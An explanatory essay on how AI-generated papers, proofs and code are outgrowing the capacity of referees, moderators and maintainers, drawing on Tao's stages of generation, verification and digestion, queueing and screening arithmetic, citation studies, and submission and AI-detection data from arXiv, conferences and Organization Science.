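# When AI produces more research than people can read: papers, proofs and code

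## What do researchers have to read, check and judge?

AI systems can now write research papers, mathematical proofs and software faster than qualified people can read them. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, runs a website that collects the problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. In Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026), Bloom describes a growing number of 100- to 200-page papers from people who had an AI system generate a proof, check it and write it up: "no human has read it, and no human is going to read it."

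Some of those papers may well be correct, but nobody will know until a competent person spends hours or days on them, and the number of such people has not kept up with the number of papers. A result becomes part of science, or of a working piece of software, only after others have read it, checked it and decided that it matters. When documents become easy to produce, the time and judgement needed to assess them become scarce.

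### From author to accepted knowledge

Researchers in physics, mathematics and computer science usually post a paper publicly as a preprint before peer review. Most of these preprints go to arXiv, a server that the physicist Paul Ginsparg set up in 1991. The first expert to see a paper there is a moderator, who lightly checks that it is in scope and scholarly in form. According to arXiv's page for *Volunteer Moderators*, a moderator typically screens ten papers a day in about ten minutes. If the moderator sees nothing wrong, the paper goes up without further action from them. Hundreds of subject experts volunteer as moderators, while arXiv's staff check technical requirements. In an interview with the ethnographer Singh (2025), Ginsparg called moderation "career review" rather than peer review, because an experienced moderator can often tell at a glance whether an author knows the field's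 literature and methods.

Formal peer review starts when a journal receives the paper. An editor decides whether it deserves a full reading and asks specialists, called referees, to judge whether it is right, new and important. Some large journals employ their editors, but referees rarely get a fee. In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) describes editors and referees as volunteers who get little credit, though their work turns one person's achievement into something a whole field can use. After publication, the paper reaches its intended readers, researchers who want to build on it. They draw salaries, but nobody pays them to read this particular paper.

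A mathematical proof goes through the same process but takes more work. One wrong step can invalidate the whole argument, so a referee has to follow the reasoning closely. In the years after publication, other mathematicians shorten the proof, find the general statement behind it and connect it to neighbouring results, until somebody can teach it to graduate students. By then, in Tao's phrase, the result has "its right proof rather than its first proof". Tao considers this later work the slowest and most valuable part of the process.

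Software has a shorter review path. In an open-source project, where anyone may read the code and offer improvements, an author proposes a change by opening a pull request, which shows the lines of code to be added or removed. A maintainer, who is responsible for reviewing the project's changes and reports, reads it before it becomes part of the code. The maintainer checks whether the code works, whether it opens a security hole, and whether the project wants the feature, since the maintainer may have to repair it long after its author has moved on. Maintainers also read bug reports, and reports of security flaws take priority over everything else. Some maintainers do this work as part of a paid job, but many do not. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the development of curl, a widely used program for transferring data over networks, tells audiences that most projects have a single maintainer and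 that many are spare-time hobbies.

All three routes depend on expert time that somebody gives for free. This worked well enough while authors also needed a lot of time to produce their work.

### Generation, verification and digestion

In *New Mathematical Workflows in the Age of AI*, a keynote at Stanford in spring 2026, Tao divided solving a problem into three stages. Generation is finding a complete proof. Verification is making sure that the proof has no errors. Digestion is understanding its main ideas, including how it connects to earlier work, how a person might have come up with it, and which new questions it opens. Tao's practical test for digestion is whether someone can give a talk about the proof and take questions from the audience. On this view, a proof that has been generated and verified but not digested is still incomplete.

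The solution to Erdős problem 1196 shows that a proof can be verified and still be hard to digest. The problem concerns the possible size of primitive sets, which are collections of whole numbers in which no number divides any other. Liam Price, who studied some mathematics at college but left before finishing, got a correct solution of about ten pages from a GPT model. One of its key lemmas was exactly Mertens's theorem, a standard nineteenth-century result about prime numbers, but the text never mentioned this. A human author would have cited the theorem by name. The model's text proved it from scratch, so a reader could confirm every line and still mistake a standard result for the main new idea.

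In this case people did the missing work. Price, who admits to not knowing enough mathematics to verify such solutions, found mathematicians willing to look at this one, and in May 2026 became a co-author with Tao and others of a paper on the problem. Few machine-written proofs will get that much expert attention. Tao reports in his essay that dozens of AI-generated submissions are already in the Erdős database, and that no expert has volunteered to vouch for a substantial number of them.

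The three stages carry over to other research, though less neatly. In an experimental science, generation covers the experiment, the analysis and the write-up; verification means checking the data and statistics, and ideally running the study again; digestion means working out what the finding changes. Thoroughness can make a paper harder to digest. *The cost of AI Over-Gloss* (2026) describes admirably rigorous papers that are hard to take in because they have 60-page appendices of supplementary analyses, each of which now takes seconds instead of an afternoon. In software, a change can pass every automated test even though no maintainer understands it well enough to fix it when it breaks.

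Engineers and other mathematicians can use a true theorem even if nobody understands its proof, and some tedious results probably deserve no more than that. Tao partly agrees, and would happily hand over the routine recalculation of constants in number theory. But somebody still has to know that the theorem exists, exactly what it states and where it applies. *A software infrastructure proposal for mathematical research with AI agents* (2026) raises the same difficulty for libraries of machine-checked proofs that grow faster than anyone can read them: if no mathematician has read a theorem, it is hard to say in what sense mathematicians know it.

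### Slop and high-quality volume

People who complain about all this output often call it slop. The programmer Simon Willison uses the word for AI-generated content that is both unrequested and unreviewed. That definition suits a social media feed but is too broad for research, because it would include an unread 200-page proof even if the proof were correct and the theorem important. Here it works better to reserve the word for machine-made work that looks competent but is wrong, empty or redundant, which excludes correct and useful work, however much of it there is.

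LWN, a news site for open-source developers, describes an early example that Stenberg dealt with at curl. A security report looked credible and included a session from a debugger, a tool programmers use to watch code run. But the session was fake, and the function the report blamed did not exist in curl. Stenberg spent far too long on the report before finding this out.

Redundancy is harder to spot because it does not show in the text. On Christmas morning 2025, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate who works with Price, posted what the two believed was the first Erdős problem that a language model had solved on its own. Within hours, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the question in a 1977 paper.

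High-quality volume is output that is mostly correct and useful but exceeds what people can read and act on. Stenberg described it in an April 2026 blog post, *High-Quality Chaos*. After a year of complaining about junk, Stenberg reported that security submissions had risen in both number and quality. The maintainers still had a queue, but it was now full of submissions worth reading.

Slop and an excess of good work call for different remedies because discarding them has different consequences. Nobody loses anything when a maintainer deletes a report about an imaginary function, so projects can fight slop by removing the rewards for sending it, making submission harder, or rejecting it after a quick look. Deleting a report of a genuine security flaw leaves a hole that an attacker may find. Punishing the senders would hardly be fair either, since they did what the project asked. An excess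 of good work calls for more review capacity, meaning the number of items that qualified people can judge properly in a given time, or better triage, a quick first judgement of which items deserve full review. Triage of good work is unpleasant because it means deciding which useful items will wait.

Both kinds arrive in the same queue, and nobody can sort them without reading them. An essayist for the technology publisher O'Reilly writes that a maintainer has to do most of the work of validating a bug report to learn whether it is real. A bad report can therefore take as much time as a good one. Automatic sorting was not much help as of 2025, at least for prose. *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (2025) reports that standard text metrics failed to match human annotators' judgements of qualities such as relevance and coherence. Capable language models of the time could not reliably identify the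 slop either.

### Too many books

In *Too Much to Know*, the historian Ann Blair (2011) explains that readers in antiquity and the Middle Ages already complained about the abundance of books, and that they coped by using summaries, excerpts arranged under subject headings and, from the thirteenth century, alphabetical indexes.

Print intensified the complaint that there were too many books. In 1545 the Swiss scholar Conrad Gessner published the *Bibliotheca universalis*, an attempt to catalogue all known books in the learned languages. He lamented the "confusing and harmful abundance of books" in its preface, and called on kings, princes and the learned to act. The historian Madeline McMahon points out that the catalogue, itself enormous, added to the abundance and needed a separate volume of thematic indexes to be usable. Later aids to reading have often had the same problems.

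A more lasting answer came in 1665, when Denis de Sallo in Paris and Henry Oldenburg in London founded the first scholarly journals. The O'Reilly essayist interprets these journals as a filter. Printing had made publishing cheap, but getting Oldenburg to accept work was still hard, so readers who trusted his selection could spend their time on what he published. Twenty years later, the French scholar Adrien Baillet, whom Blair quotes in *Reading Strategies for Coping With Information Overload ca. 1550-1700*, still feared that the multitude of books would plunge the coming centuries into barbarism like that after the fall of Rome.

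Baillet was wrong, which is some comfort. The timing is less comforting, since 120 years passed between Gessner's preface and the first journals.

In 1971 the economist Herbert Simon argued that information uses up the attention of the people who receive it, whereas most people who worried about overload thought about the supply of information. *Economics of information overload* (2015) quotes, in its original context, his remark that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention." On this view, a document takes up each reader's time even if it cost nothing to write, so an organisation with plenty of documents has to decide how to use its readers' time.

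### What has changed

Gessner's printers could copy a book cheaply, but a person still had to write it, and until very recently the same was true of research. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, a post on arXiv's blog, Kat Boboris (2026) recalls that before AI there was a clear limit to how fast anyone could produce independent papers, and moderators could restrain the few authors who went well beyond it. Boboris now considers that limit "up for debate".

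The effort that research required kept the number of papers down, and it also meant that an author who had spent months on a proof had usually checked and understood it along the way. As Tao observes, a field could therefore reward people for producing results and get much of the checking and understanding as well. A well-formed paper with a proper bibliography also suggested that its author knew the subject, and a moderator with ten minutes relied on such hints. Ginsparg saw that these hints had lost their value when, on a hike, his son asked a chatbot how to publicise a nonexistent theory of the universe. In under five minutes, the chatbot produced a complete paper with figures and references, and instructions for submitting it to arXiv.

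AI has reduced the work of producing a paper more than the work of judging one. The O'Reilly essayist had a coding agent, Claude Code, research an idea and write it up, and it returned a full paper with data from experiments it had actually run. The essayist guessed that a specialist would need two or three minutes to recognise the paper as slop, and quite a bit longer to describe its main faults. These are one person's guesses about one bad paper. A good paper would take much longer to judge, because it has no fatal error at which the reader can stop.

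Some judging has become easier. In mathematics, formal proof, in which a program checks every step of an argument written in a precise language, has taken over part of the referee's job. Understanding is harder to hand over to machines. According to The Stanford Daily's *‘Like space aliens landing’* (2026), Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told the same Stanford meeting that people may be able to outsource thinking within a few years but will have to do the understanding themselves.

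Tao acknowledges that the strain began before AI. The literature was already growing, major proofs were getting longer, and journals struggled to find referees. Mathematicians had also met opaque proofs before. The first proof of Szemerédi's theorem, a famous result about regular patterns in sets of whole numbers, was notoriously hard to follow. When someone at Stanford brought it up, Tao agreed that others had later found clearer proofs and that the field had gained from them. But in those days, the people who could understand proofs could roughly keep up with the people producing them. Tao asked the audience to imagine ten or a hundred results of that difficulty, with only one mathematician of the calibre of Timothy Gowers or Ronald Graham to make sense of them.

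## Why does a review system break down when output outgrows its readers?

Suppose a journal's referees can judge 100 papers a month and 90 arrive, so decisions come quickly. If arrivals then rise by a tenth, to 99, the referees can still handle every paper, but the average paper takes ten times as long to get a decision. A journal can therefore seem to be keeping up until shortly before it has serious delays.

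### Queues

The numbers come from a textbook model of a queue. Let λ be the average number of papers that arrive in a month, and μ the number the referees could judge in a month if they never ran out of work. Papers arrive at random, the referees take them in order, and some need more time than others. As long as λ is smaller than μ, the mean time from arrival to decision, W, is

W = 1/(μ − λ).

With μ = 100, the formula gives these results:

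| Arrivals a month (λ) | Mean time to decision | Papers in the system, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.02 months (about 14 hours) | 1 |
| 90 | 0.1 months (3 days) | 9 |
| 99 | 1 month | 99 |
| 110 | no stable average | backlog grows by 10 a month |

Delay depends on the spare capacity, μ − λ. Random arrivals come in clumps, and referees with spare capacity for ten papers a month soon clear a clump. With spare capacity for only one, they take far longer, and the next clump arrives before they have finished. Above 100 arrivals a month, the backlog grows without limit. Real referees work in parallel and take weeks over a report, so actual waits are much longer than these, but as spare capacity runs out, they rise in the same way.

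The formula treats λ and μ as fixed, but in practice both change under strain. Bergstrom and Gross (2026), in *Screening, sorting, and the feedback cycles that imperil peer review*, modelled how authors decide whether to submit to an elite journal. An author submits if the reward for getting in, multiplied by the chance of acceptance, is greater than the cost of submitting. If the reward is five times the cost, anyone with a better than one-in-five chance will submit. Overworked referees judge less accurately, which gives weaker papers a better chance, so more authors find it worthwhile to submit. Rejected papers also go to other journals, where they count as new arrivals. *A scoping review of simulation models of peer review* describes a simulation by Tan and colleagues in which extra submissions improve a journal up to a saturation point and make it worse after that.

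Reviewers may also withdraw. *The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026) presents an economic model in which reviewers decide how much time to give based on how much science they expect it to establish. When research becomes easier to produce, weak researchers can imitate strong ones, so reviewers spend more of their time on weak work and some stop reviewing. Past a certain point, the total amount of verified knowledge stops growing and may fall, even if editors assign reviews as well as possible. In the model, this harm occurs only if editors can't see quality in advance.

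Evidence that reviewers are withdrawing is weaker than it first appears. Achim cites industry data showing that reviewers accepted 43% of invitations in 2018 and 22% in 2024. But the number of invitations more than doubled in the same data, so editors got about the same number of acceptances by sending twice as many invitations.

### Backpressure and load shedding

Programmers have long had to deal with overloaded queues. In *I'm not feeling the async pressure*, the programmer Armin Ronacher (2020) explains the choices using airport luggage. A worker who loads bags into containers runs out of containers. The worker can let the bags pile up (buffering), throw some away (dropping, or load shedding), or tell the airport to accept no more bags until containers arrive. The last option is called backpressure, resistance that travels back up the line and slows the flow at its source.

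Buffering often wastes the most work, though it seems the kindest choice because it turns nobody away. A bag that reaches Paris ten days late is no use to a traveller who stayed for seven. Ronacher applies the point to software projects in *The Final Bottleneck*, an essay from February 2026, when OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, had more than 2,500 pull requests waiting. After a while, many pull requests no longer fit because the code around them has changed, and their authors may have lost interest. Maintainers who review them in order spend their time on changes that nobody can use any more.

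Ronacher argues that once input outgrows throughput, a system can keep working only through backpressure (slowing the input) and load shedding (dropping some of it). Pi, another open-source project, does both. It automatically closes pull requests from people its maintainers do not already trust, and it sometimes pauses all contributions for a "vacation".

Journals shed load by desk rejection, in which an editor turns a paper down without sending it to referees. The submission limits that several conferences have adopted are a form of backpressure. In Bergstrom and Gross's model of a single journal, desk rejection benefits authors, readers and referees, though the benefit shrinks as editors' quick judgements become less accurate. When several journals share the same referees, each desk-rejects too few papers, because the referee fatigue it causes also affects the other journals.

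### Reviewer load

Turning work away would be unnecessary if μ grew as fast as λ. Science has a built-in way of achieving this, since authors also serve as reviewers. Let A be the number of authors active in a year, and p the average number of papers per author, with each joint paper divided among its co-authors so that nothing counts twice. Let r be the number of reviews each paper needs, and f the fraction of authors who are able and willing to review. The field then needs r × A × p reviews from f × A reviewers, so each reviewer's load is

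(r × A × p)/(f × A) = r × p/f.

Each reviewer's load doesn't depend on how many authors the field has. If each paper needs three reviews, authors write half a paper a year on average, and half of them review, then each reviewer must write three reviews a year. If AI helps every author write twice as much, the load doubles, because the number of reviewers stays the same. The load also doubles if the share of authors who review falls by half, for example because most of the new authors are beginners.

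Up to 2025, most of the growth in computer science papers was the kind a review system can manage. *Behind the Paper Explosion* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) measures how much of the growth came from more authors and how much from more papers per author. More authors accounted for nearly all of it, both before and after the release of ChatGPT. At the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large machine-learning conference, they accounted for slightly more than all of it, because average output per author fell a little.

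That average combines two opposite changes. Authors who published in both 2021 and 2025 raised their output, but an influx of newcomers with few papers each pulled the mean back down. Newcomers also add less review capacity than the same number of established authors would. ICLR's organisers found that about 20% of submissions to the 2026 conference had no author qualified to review. But Li and colleagues found that most authors new to arXiv's computer science section had already published elsewhere, so many of them may be able to review.

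ICLR (2026) counted 76,139 reviews by 18,054 reviewers for its 2026 conference, or about four each. NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, received 30,709 submissions in 2026. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei, 2026) estimates that reviewing them took about 184,000 hours, or 92 years of full-time work, assuming three reviews per paper and two hours per review. Three-quarters of those hours went to papers that the conference rejected.

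More recent figures from computational linguistics look worse. ACL Rolling Review's *An explanatory letter on the ARR May 2026 cycle* (2026) compares the January and May rounds of a service that reviews papers for the field's conferences. Submissions rose by 62%, from 10,518 to 17,087, while the number of reviewers rose by 23%, from 8,633 to 10,636. The number of area chairs, who oversee the reviewers, hardly changed, so each had 12 submissions instead of about seven. Part of the jump is probably seasonal, since some rounds are always busier than others. The organisers described a "luxury problem" of too many properly prepared papers submitted in good faith, rather than an influx of junk.

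Most researchers cannot judge a given paper, and many of those who can will decline to review it. Global totals can obscure this shortage. In *Have we already hit the peer review breaking point?*, Mark Hahnel imagines a tenfold rise in publications that would require 200 to 300 million reviews a year, and concludes that the world's roughly 20 million researchers could not keep up even if they did nothing else. However, that works out to only 10 to 15 reviews each a year, which is a heavy load but hardly a full-time job.

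### Screening

If reviewers cannot read every paper, they need a quick way to discard weak ones. Suppose there are G good papers and B bad ones, and a filter correctly classifies a share s of each kind. The filter passes s × G good papers and (1 − s) × B bad ones.

Suppose a filter is right about 90% of good papers and 90% of bad ones. Out of 1,000 papers, of which 100 are good, it passes 90 good papers and 90 bad ones, so half of the papers that pass are good. If easier writing raises the total to 10,000 while the number of good papers stays at 100, the filter passes the same 90 good papers along with 990 bad ones, and only one in twelve of the papers that pass is good.

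The filter is as accurate as before, but it lets more bad papers through because there are many more of them. It would have to stop more than 99% of them to restore the even chance that a paper that passes is good. Adding a second filter of the same quality would nearly restore it, leaving 81 good papers and 99 bad ones, if the two filters' mistakes were independent. But two filters that both reward fluent prose would pass many of the same bad papers.

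Whether a 90% filter is realistic depends on the papers. In 2014 and again in 2021, NeurIPS gave a sample of submissions to two independent committees, and both times the second committee rejected about half of what the first had accepted. In a simulation that Arbuzov and colleagues fitted to these experiments, reviewers accept only 5% of papers from the bottom half, which is better than the 90% filter. But they also accept only 74% of papers ranked between the top 3% and the top 10%, which is considerably worse. The simulation defines quality as whatever reviewers' judgements have in common, so a prejudice they all shared would count as quality.

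A better filter helps as long as most of the added papers are bad. If AI multiplied the good papers as well, so that 1,000 of the 10,000 were good, the 90% filter would pass 900 good papers and 900 bad ones. The mix would be no worse than before, but readers would have 1,800 papers to read instead of 180.

### Attention

Even if every paper were good, each person would read a smaller share of them as the number grew. Someone who can properly read 100 papers a year would read 10% of the field's output if it produced 1,000 that year, and 1% if it produced 10,000. Testing papers for correctness wouldn't help that person choose which to read, because every paper would pass.

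The effect on a whole community is larger than these percentages suggest. Suppose a specialty has 50 people who each read 100 papers a year, chosen at random. With 1,000 good papers, the average paper gets five readers and almost none goes unread. With 10,000, about 60% go unread. Two colleagues would on average have read 10 of the same papers in the first case and only one in the second, which leaves them little to discuss.

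In *AI-Augmented Research*, Kuhle (2026) modelled readers who can ignore a paper, trust it or check it. Let ρ be the chance that a given author's paper is correct, V the value of using a correct result, D the damage from using a wrong one and k the effort of checking. On average, ignoring a paper yields nothing, trusting it yields ρV − (1 − ρ)D, and checking it first yields ρV − k. Checking is therefore the best choice only for authors whose ρ lies between k/V and 1 − k/D.

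If V = 1, D = 2 and the cost of checking is 0.2, readers check authors whose ρ is between 0.2 and 0.9. As papers multiply, each hour of checking has more competing uses, so its effective cost rises. At a cost of 0.5, readers check only authors whose ρ is between 0.5 and 0.75. Once the cost reaches two-thirds, they check no one, ignoring unknown authors and trusting established ones. Kuhle also shows that the range widens again if AI lowers the cost of checking faster than the cost of writing.

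Reputation already affects people who do read the paper. In an experiment that Kuhle cites, referees assessed the same manuscript with different author information. When it listed only a Nobel laureate as author, 23% recommended rejection, compared with 48% when it listed no author and 65% when it listed only a junior co-author.

### Does volume slow a field down?

If crowded readers fall back on what they already know, new work should find it harder to break through in large fields. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, looked for this in 90 million papers from 1960 to 2014 and the 1.8 billion citations connected with them. They divided the papers into 241 subjects, counted how many appeared in each subject each year, and compared citation patterns in small and large years. Electrical and electronic engineering shows what happened as one field grew:

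| Papers a year | Citations to the top 0.1% of papers | Citations to the top 1% | Citations to the bottom half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.5% | 8.6% | 43.7% |
| 50,000 | 3.5% | 11.9% | just over 20% |
| 100,000 | 5.7% | 16.7% | just over 20% |

The ranking of the most-cited papers also changed less from year to year in larger fields. Across all subjects, Chu and Evans measured how closely the ranking of the 50 most-cited papers matched the next year's, on a scale where 1 means no change. The figure rose from 0.25 in fields with 1,000 papers a year to 0.74 in fields with 100,000. In a small field, a paper that eventually reached the top 0.1% typically took nine years to do so, as readers gradually passed it on. In the largest fields, such papers typically took less than a year, but a new paper was less likely to reach the top 0.1% at all.

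Chu and Evans offer two explanations. First, overloaded readers understand a new paper by relating it to a famous one, so authors tie their work to famous papers and avoid ideas that do not fit. Second, new ideas that arrive too quickly keep each other from spreading. Similarly, a grain of sand dropped on a still pile can set off an avalanche across all of it, but when sand pours down quickly, many small slides interfere with each other and none spreads far.

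Large fields also tend to be old, and an older field may have settled on its classics for good reasons. In *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, Chu and Evans checked whether size still mattered after they controlled for the year and for permanent differences between subjects. A tenfold increase in papers still raised the year-to-year match, but by only 0.09, compared with about 0.25 in the raw figures. Age and differences between fields therefore seem to account for much of the original pattern, and they concede that they cannot directly rule out maturity as the cause.

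Differences in how younger researchers cite don't seem to fully explain why top papers are cited more in larger fields. In electrical engineering, the same author was about two percentage points more likely to cite a top paper when the field was ten times larger. Crowding apparently also changes the habits of people who trained when the field was smaller.

The study's weakest evidence is its disruption score, which is meant to show whether later papers cite a work instead of the sources it built on. The share of papers with a positive score fell from 49% in fields with 1,000 papers a year to 13% in fields with 100,000. *The disruption index is biased by citation inflation* (2023) argues that the score drifts towards zero because reference lists have grown longer. *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (2024) adds that changing citation habits distort it further. Both papers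 dispute a different study's claim that science has become less disruptive over time, but the objection applies wherever reference lists and field size grow together. The original study's findings on citation shares and rankings do not use the score.

A field can progress even when its most-cited papers rarely change. The most-cited paper in molecular biology, which describes a method for measuring protein, was published in 1976 and has ranked first every year since 1982. Yet, as Chu and Evans acknowledge, nobody would call the field stagnant. Their data support the claim that attention concentrates as fields grow, but it is much less certain that discovery slows as a result.

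AI could relieve the crowding if it spread researchers over more topics. So far it may have done the opposite, according to *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024), which Nature published in January 2026. The researchers examined 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in six natural sciences, and trained a language model to recognise from titles and abstracts which ones used AI methods. It found about 311,000. Most of these predate chatbots, so the study is mainly about AI as a research tool rather than machine-written papers.

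Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who did not, and received 4.84 times as many citations. To measure breadth, Hao and colleagues placed papers in a mathematical space where similar ones lie close together, and found that samples of AI papers spread out 4.63% less than samples of other papers. Papers that cited the same AI study were also 22% less likely to cite each other, which Hao's team describes as "lonely crowds" working on popular problems with little contact.

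The individual advantage may arise because productive, well-funded scientists are quicker to try new tools. The gap persisted when Hao and colleagues compared people with similar early careers, but they acknowledge that they cannot fully establish cause. They also found that AI use clusters where data are plentiful and has almost no relation to a topic's earlier impact or funding priority. This suggests that the narrowing comes from AI drawing people towards problems with good data, which is a different mechanism from crowding by volume.

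Abstracts that mention neural networks resemble one another, and this alone could also bring AI papers closer together in a space built from text. The 4.63% is a difference between AI papers and other papers, so it does not show that science as a whole has narrowed by that amount. The study gives good reason to doubt that higher individual output automatically broadens a field, but it offers little evidence of how much machine-written papers have narrowed one.

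### Do unread papers cost anything?

A sceptic could accept the arithmetic and still see no problem, because researchers have always ignored most of what others publish, and an unopened paper takes up a little disk space and no attention.

Unread research does little harm where nobody is obliged to read it. If someone posts a correct but obscure theorem and no one looks at it, other mathematicians are hardly worse off than if the author had never written it. They may even be better off, since someone who needs the theorem in ten years might find it through a search. A growing archive of such results is mostly a missed opportunity, and better search tools could recover some of its value later.

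The argument fails when someone has to make a decision, such as an editor who must accept or reject a submission, or a hiring committee that must choose among candidates whether or not its members have read their papers. ICLR's organisers, explaining why their conference reviews papers, point out that institutions use publication to allocate jobs, tenure, grants and computing power, and that outsiders rely on it when they make policy or business decisions. Those rewards also give researchers a reason to keep writing papers. In Kuhle's model, authors with no readers go on writing because a longer publication list still helps them.

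People who have to decide on a paper must either find time to read it or judge it by something other than its content. Software maintainers are even less free to ignore what they receive, because any unread security report may describe a real flaw.

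## How much more is being written, and how good is it?

arXiv's monthly submissions took eight years to double, then nearly doubled again in two. Boboris gives totals of 9,869 for September 2016, 20,569 for September 2024 and 40,363 for September 2026. Growth averaged about 10% a year up to 2024 and 40% a year after that. In October 2026, when arXiv began capping each author's submissions, it still received a record 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). arXiv's own running count, *Monthly Submissions* (2026), stood at 2,980,812 in March 2026, after more than 34 years. At September's rate, the server would receive as many again in about six.

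September's submissions also produced almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators, more than one for every five papers. A first look at all 40,363 papers would take about 670 hours at one minute each. Settling the tickets would take more than twice as long, even at ten minutes each.

ArXiv's monthly rejections have also risen fivefold, to more than 2,400, while submissions rose by just over half, according to Briefly's *How AI slop is causing a crisis in computer science*, a digest of Elizabeth Gibney's report in Nature. The share of papers that moderators reject therefore roughly tripled. Growth also varies widely by subject. In a blog post criticising the cap, Avasthi (2026) says arXiv's artificial intelligence category grew more than sixfold in two years.

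Machine-learning conferences have grown at a similar pace. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML, 2026) received 24,661 submissions to its main track in 2026, up from 12,107 in 2025 (Paper Copilot, *ICML 2025 Venue Overview*). It accepted about 27% in both years, so the number of accepted papers also doubled, from 3,260 to 6,552. The steady acceptance rate is weak evidence that quality held up, because a conference can accept the same share of papers however good or bad they are. In *What’s New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*, the conference's chairs, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, complain of "thinly sliced contributions", meaning many papers with small variations on one theme, and think generative AI has made the problem worse.

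Journals outside computer science are also receiving more submissions. Josh Dahl, who runs ScholarOne, a system that journals use to handle manuscripts, reports in *Is Growth Always Good News?*, a guest post for The Scholarly Kitchen, that submissions to its journals were 33% higher in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, after 17% growth the year before. Submissions rose 81% at journals that had received fewer than 15 papers a quarter, and 20% at those that had received more than 1,500. Part of the 81% may be a statistical artefact, since some journals with low counts will have had an unusually quiet quarter and would have recovered anyway.

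Between 2022 and 2025, ScholarOne's editors made 43% more decisions and 72% more desk rejections. Desk rejections per acceptance rose from 1.69 to 2.49, which implies that acceptances grew by only about 17%. Either the added papers were weaker or busy editors became stricter. Dahl acknowledges that the data cannot show how much of the surge is legitimate growth and how much is low-effort work.

### How much of it do machines write?

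Researchers estimate the machine-written share either by counting words or with a trained detector, a model that has learned from many examples to tell human text from machine text. Pangram, a commercial detector, splits a document into passages of about 400 words and scores each from 0 (human) to 1 (machine). *More Versus Better* (Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) cites an independent test from 2025 in which Pangram wrongly flagged fewer than one in a thousand human texts and missed between 0.45% and 3.8% of texts by models of that time. A paper that a person drafted and a chatbot revised is harder to classify than the machine texts in that test, which models had written outright.

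Counting words relies on the fact that language models favour some words more than people do. Let h be the share of human abstracts that contain a certain word, m the share of machine-written abstracts that contain it, and q the share of new abstracts that do. If a fraction α of the new abstracts are machine-written, then q = (1 − α)h + αm, and so

α = (q − h)/(m − h).

Suppose a word appears in 1% of abstracts written by people, 11% of abstracts rewritten by a model, and 3% of new abstracts. The estimated share of new abstracts written or rewritten by AI is then 20%. Real studies combine many words, but they have the same weaknesses as this calculation. Researchers get the rate for people from papers written before chatbots, and people's vocabulary may have changed since then. They get the rate for AI by asking one particular model to rewrite those papers. If authors have moved to a newer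 model that uses the word in only 6% of abstracts, the true share is 40%, twice the estimate.

Both methods work better on thousands of papers than on one, because a small, known error rate can be used to correct a total but can't show whether a particular author has been wrongly accused. Even for totals, estimates differ widely, and much of the disagreement is about what to count. At Organization Science, the management journal that Gartenberg and colleagues edit, 42% of abstracts submitted after ChatGPT's release have a Pangram score above 15%, a quarter score above 30%, and a tenth score above 70%. The reported AI share therefore depends on which score is used as the cutoff.

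Estimates of AI use also depend on which part of a paper is scored. Gartenberg and colleagues scored 230 manuscripts in full and found that those with high AI scores in the abstract usually had high scores throughout. But some papers with human-looking abstracts had heavy AI use in the body, which abstract-only studies miss. Estimates vary by field and date too. *Flooded Zones Part 1* (2026) quotes Pangram's own analysis of about 19,000 ICLR submissions, which classed 61% as mostly human-written and 9% as more than half AI.

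Text that a person researched and drafted, then polished with AI, is different from text that a model generated with little human input. Gartenberg and colleagues treat AI-detector scores from 15% to 30% as collaboration with the author in charge, and scores above 70% as mainly AI-generated. They call these cut-offs judgement calls, and found that other cut-offs gave similar results. But for a short text such as an abstract, the score combines how much of the text looks machine-written with how confident the detector is, so a middling score may mean that AI lightly edited the text or only that the detector was unsure.

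Detectors also assess only wording, so estimates of how much text is machine-written don't measure how much research is slop. A researcher who spends two years on fieldwork and has a chatbot write up the notes may score higher than one who has an agent invent the hypothesis and run the analysis, then rewrites the text by hand. Gartenberg and colleagues used AI for their own paper's outline, phrasing and code, revised it heavily, and scored 8.8%.

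### What happened at Organization Science

Gartenberg and colleagues analysed all 6,957 first submissions to a journal from January 2021 to February 2026, including the rejected papers that outsiders rarely see, along with 10,389 reviews. They used the nearly two years before ChatGPT's release as a baseline. More than 30% of recent reviews showed some AI use.

Submissions to the journal were 42% higher in January 2024–November 2025 than in January 2022–November 2023. The COVID-19 pandemic had brought a rise of 20%. The study describes the earlier period as before ChatGPT, but ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, about halfway through. If the surge had already started by the end of that period, the true rise was larger. To cope, the journal increased its deputy editors from six to 11 and its active senior editors from about 30 to 60. Some deputy editors now handle more than 250 manuscripts a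 year.

The prose became harder to read. The study's main measure is Flesch Reading Ease, a standard formula:

score = 206.8 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word).

Adding a tenth of a syllable per word lowers the score by about 8.5 points, slightly more than adding eight words per sentence. The journal's average score barely changed from 2013 to 2022, but by January 2026 it was 1.28 standard deviations lower than in January 2021. Texts with higher AI scores had longer words, more jargon and more nouns made from verbs, such as "operationalization". They also had less passive voice, less hedging and more specific detail, as style guides usually recommend. The formula measures only how difficult a text is to read, not how precise it is.

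Editors rejected papers with heavy AI use much more often:

| AI score of abstract | Submissions | Rejected without review | Invited to revise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 15% | 2,754 | 43.7% | 11.9% |
| 15–30% | 771 | 38.9% | 13.1% |
| 30–70% | 717 | 56.8% | 5.6% |
| Above 70% | 473 | 69.6% | 3.2% |

Light use did no visible harm. The 15–30% group did slightly better, but that could easily be chance. The last column makes heavy use look somewhat worse than it was, because nearly a third of the above-70% papers that went to reviewers had neither a rejection nor an invitation to revise, compared with 6% of those below 15%. Presumably many were recent and still under review. Among reviewed papers with a decision, 15% of the heavily AI-written ones were invited to revise, compared with 23% of the human-looking ones. Most of the difference arose earlier, when editors decided which papers to send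 to reviewers.

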